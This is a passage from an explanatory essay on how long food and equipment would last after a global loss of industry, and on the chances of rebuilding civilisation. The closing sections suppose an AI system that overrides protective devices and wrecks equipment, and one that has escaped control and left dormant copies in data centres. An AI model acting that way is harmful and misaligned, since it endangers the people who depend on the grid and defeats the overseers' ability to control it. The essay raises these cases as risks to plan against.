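| Food in homes, shops and warehouses on crisis rations, world average | 1 month |
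| Prescription medicines at home | 1 to 3 months |
| Stored grain, world average | About 3 months |
| Diesel, if reserved for farming | 16 months |
| Making an advanced chip in a working factory | About 3 months |
| Making a large transformer in a working factory | 12 to 24 months |
| Building a new chip factory | 3 years or more |

The equipment takes this long to make even when the factories have electricity, materials and staff. Large transformers are often built to order for one site, so a spare from elsewhere may not fit. Repairing damaged transformers can be much quicker than building new ones. In 2013 gunmen disabled 17 transformers at a Californian substation, and the repairs took about a month, but everything around the substation was still working.

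Cole and colleagues give enough figures to apply the earlier buffer formula, B = S / (d − m), to food. They estimate each continent's stores in months of basic need, so d is 1. Their world total of 2,400 kilocalories per person is 115 per cent of what people need, which puts the need at about 2,100. Europe would grow 1,300 of these, so m is 0.62. With 6.9 months of food in store,

B = 6.9 / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 18 months.

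| Continent | Food in store | Output per person per day | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 1.7 months | 1,800 kcal | 12 months |
| Europe | 6.9 months | 1,300 kcal | 18 months |
| Asia | 3.4 months | 2,200 kcal | No deadline |
| South America | 5.0 months | 3,300 kcal | No deadline |
| North America | 9.7 months | 5,500 kcal | No deadline |
| Oceania | 13.2 months | 7,400 kcal | No deadline |

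Suppose Europe needs new transformers before its farms and food trade can recover. If making the transformers takes 12 months at full capacity, the independent repair share must be at least 66 per cent, or about 41 per cent if restored factories can help to supply the rest. If it takes 24 months, Europe runs out of food before they are ready, even with every factory working normally.

Cole and colleagues' 18-month limit for Europe, however, assumes that yields fall by 86 per cent. If they fell by less than about 77 per cent, Europe could feed itself and would have no deadline. Moersdorf and colleagues estimate a fall of 44 per cent for Europe as a whole, so the limit may not exist. That depends on how well European farmers would cope without machines and chemicals, which nobody has tested on any large scale.

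The buffers are also calculated as if food arrived steadily through the year. If Asia lost its electricity five months before the next harvest, its 3.4 months of stores would run out before the harvest came in. The averages also hide differences between countries. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) uses the United States as its test case partly because the country stores far more food per person than most others. Cities without running water would be in trouble within days, however much grain the country had.

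Industrial output can also fall by a much larger share than industrial capacity. Jehn and colleagues cite Japan in the Second World War, where losing about 30 per cent of industrial capacity reduced production by about 80 per cent. A factory short of one essential part may produce nothing, so counting undamaged buildings would overestimate the independent repair share.

### Mass death, collapse and permanent collapse

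A catastrophe can kill a large share of the population without ending civilisation. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans in the 14th century, but towns, courts and trade survived. Denkenberger and colleagues use a definition of collapse that includes widespread conflict and the end of government and long-distance trade. They think a loss of industry is unlikely to cause human extinction directly. Even if 90 per cent of people died, about 800 million would be left, roughly the world's population in 1750.

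Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a regional disaster would become global only if it spread while weakening the institutions, alternative suppliers and technical expertise that would normally contain it. Some places would probably hold out longer than others. Jehn and colleagues suggest Australia and New Zealand, which are remote and grow plenty of food but would still need some trade. Countries that kept their industry could help the others rebuild, but they might instead do nothing or invade, as Denkenberger and colleagues note.

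Survivors would start with great advantages over the people who first built an industrial society. They would have crops, livestock, books, tools and large amounts of refined metal, and would know that electric motors and vaccines are possible. Rodriguez (2022), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, concluded that survivors could industrialise again, though perhaps much more slowly than the first time. The post's research is now labelled outdated, and according to 80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience*, there has been very little research on the subject.

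History partly supports this optimism. People developed complex societies independently in several parts of the world, and later societies rebuilt after the Bronze Age collapse and the fall of Rome. But recovery could be very slow. Rome may have had a million inhabitants at its height, and no western European city matched that until London around 1800. Those collapses were also regional, so people elsewhere preserved knowledge and trade. Most people in the ancient world already farmed, while most people in rich countries today have never grown a meal's worth of food.

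Denkenberger and colleagues give several reasons why civilisation might not recover. People have used up much of the coal, oil and ore that was easiest to reach, the climate may become less stable than it has been for the past 10,000 years, and survivors might lose technical knowledge for good. Ore depletion is the weakest of these reasons, because cities and landfills contain metal that is easier to work than ore. Fuel is a bigger problem, because although wood and water power could support some industry, it is unclear whether they could support enough industry to make solar panels or large dams before the surviving machines wore out.

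Another disaster might also interrupt the rebuilding. In the two versions of their model, Denkenberger and colleagues put the average chance of a near-total loss of industry at 0.3 and 0.09 per cent a year. If those risks stayed the same and rebuilding took 200 years, the chance of finishing without another such loss would be 55 per cent at the higher risk and 84 per cent at the lower. These odds are probably too pessimistic, since an EMP or a cyberattack can do little to a society that has no grid. Survivors could also try again. If each attempt independently had a 55 per cent chance of success, the chance that five attempts would all fail is only about 2 per cent. Repeated shocks are therefore most likely to prevent recovery if each one uses up something that the next attempt needs, such as fuel, or people who remember how things worked.

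Numerical estimates of permanent harm rely on opinion. Denkenberger and colleagues asked the audience at a 2018 effective altruism conference how much a global loss of industry would reduce humanity's long-term potential. The average answer was 16 per cent, while Sandberg's estimate averaged 7 per cent. They disagreed much more about the value of preparation. The audience's answers implied that spending about $30 million would remove 40 per cent of the harm, while Sandberg's estimate was 3 per cent. The audience had just heard a talk on the subject and could choose only from broad ranges, so its answers are weak evidence about the real risk.

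### When the machines are still intact

An EMP or a severe solar storm might force engineers to replace transformers and electronics, but an AI failure could leave most of that equipment intact, along with the tractors, fertiliser plants and power stations. Engineers would then mainly have to install and check older software while equipment was run by hand. Maersk rebuilt its laptops in four weeks. If Europe could restore its food system in that time with its full repair capacity, it would need an independent repair share of only about 5 per cent to finish within the 18-month buffer above, compared with 66 per cent if it had to replace transformers that take a year to make.

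Older software might not run on current machines, even if someone has kept a clean copy. Manual control may not be available either. Jehn and colleagues warn that the more modern a grid is, the less likely it is that operators can switch it to manual control as Ukraine did. A country that removed its hand-operated switches would first have to make and install new ones, which would also require working factories.

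An AI failure might also damage equipment. At the 2008 hearing, Graham pointed out that the blackout of August 2003 in the north-eastern United States damaged nothing in the power system, because its protective devices worked, and power was back within two days. He expected an EMP to destroy some of those devices, and other equipment could then burn out. An AI system that could override protective devices might have the same effect. Software has destroyed machinery before, when the Stuxnet worm wrecked uranium enrichment centrifuges in Iran. Keeping the last layer of protection out of the AI's control could therefore mean that repairs take days instead of years.

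Denkenberger and colleagues describe a pandemic scenario that is closer to an AI failure than an EMP is. Nothing breaks at first, but too few staff come to work. Crews cannot repair small faults, the power stations shut down, and too few people are available to restart them. Phones, water and fuel supplies then fail, so the grid cannot get spare parts. If AI ran the power stations and most of their human staff had left years earlier, an AI failure would create the same shortage in one morning. Experienced staff might return to work after a pandemic, but a utility that had stopped training operators would have nobody to call back.

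People might also cut off the electricity on purpose, which Denkenberger and colleagues mention as a possible way to stop an AI system that had escaped control. The power stations would be intact, but checking every data centre and backup for dormant copies could take months, and food stores would shrink in the meantime, as they would after a solar storm.
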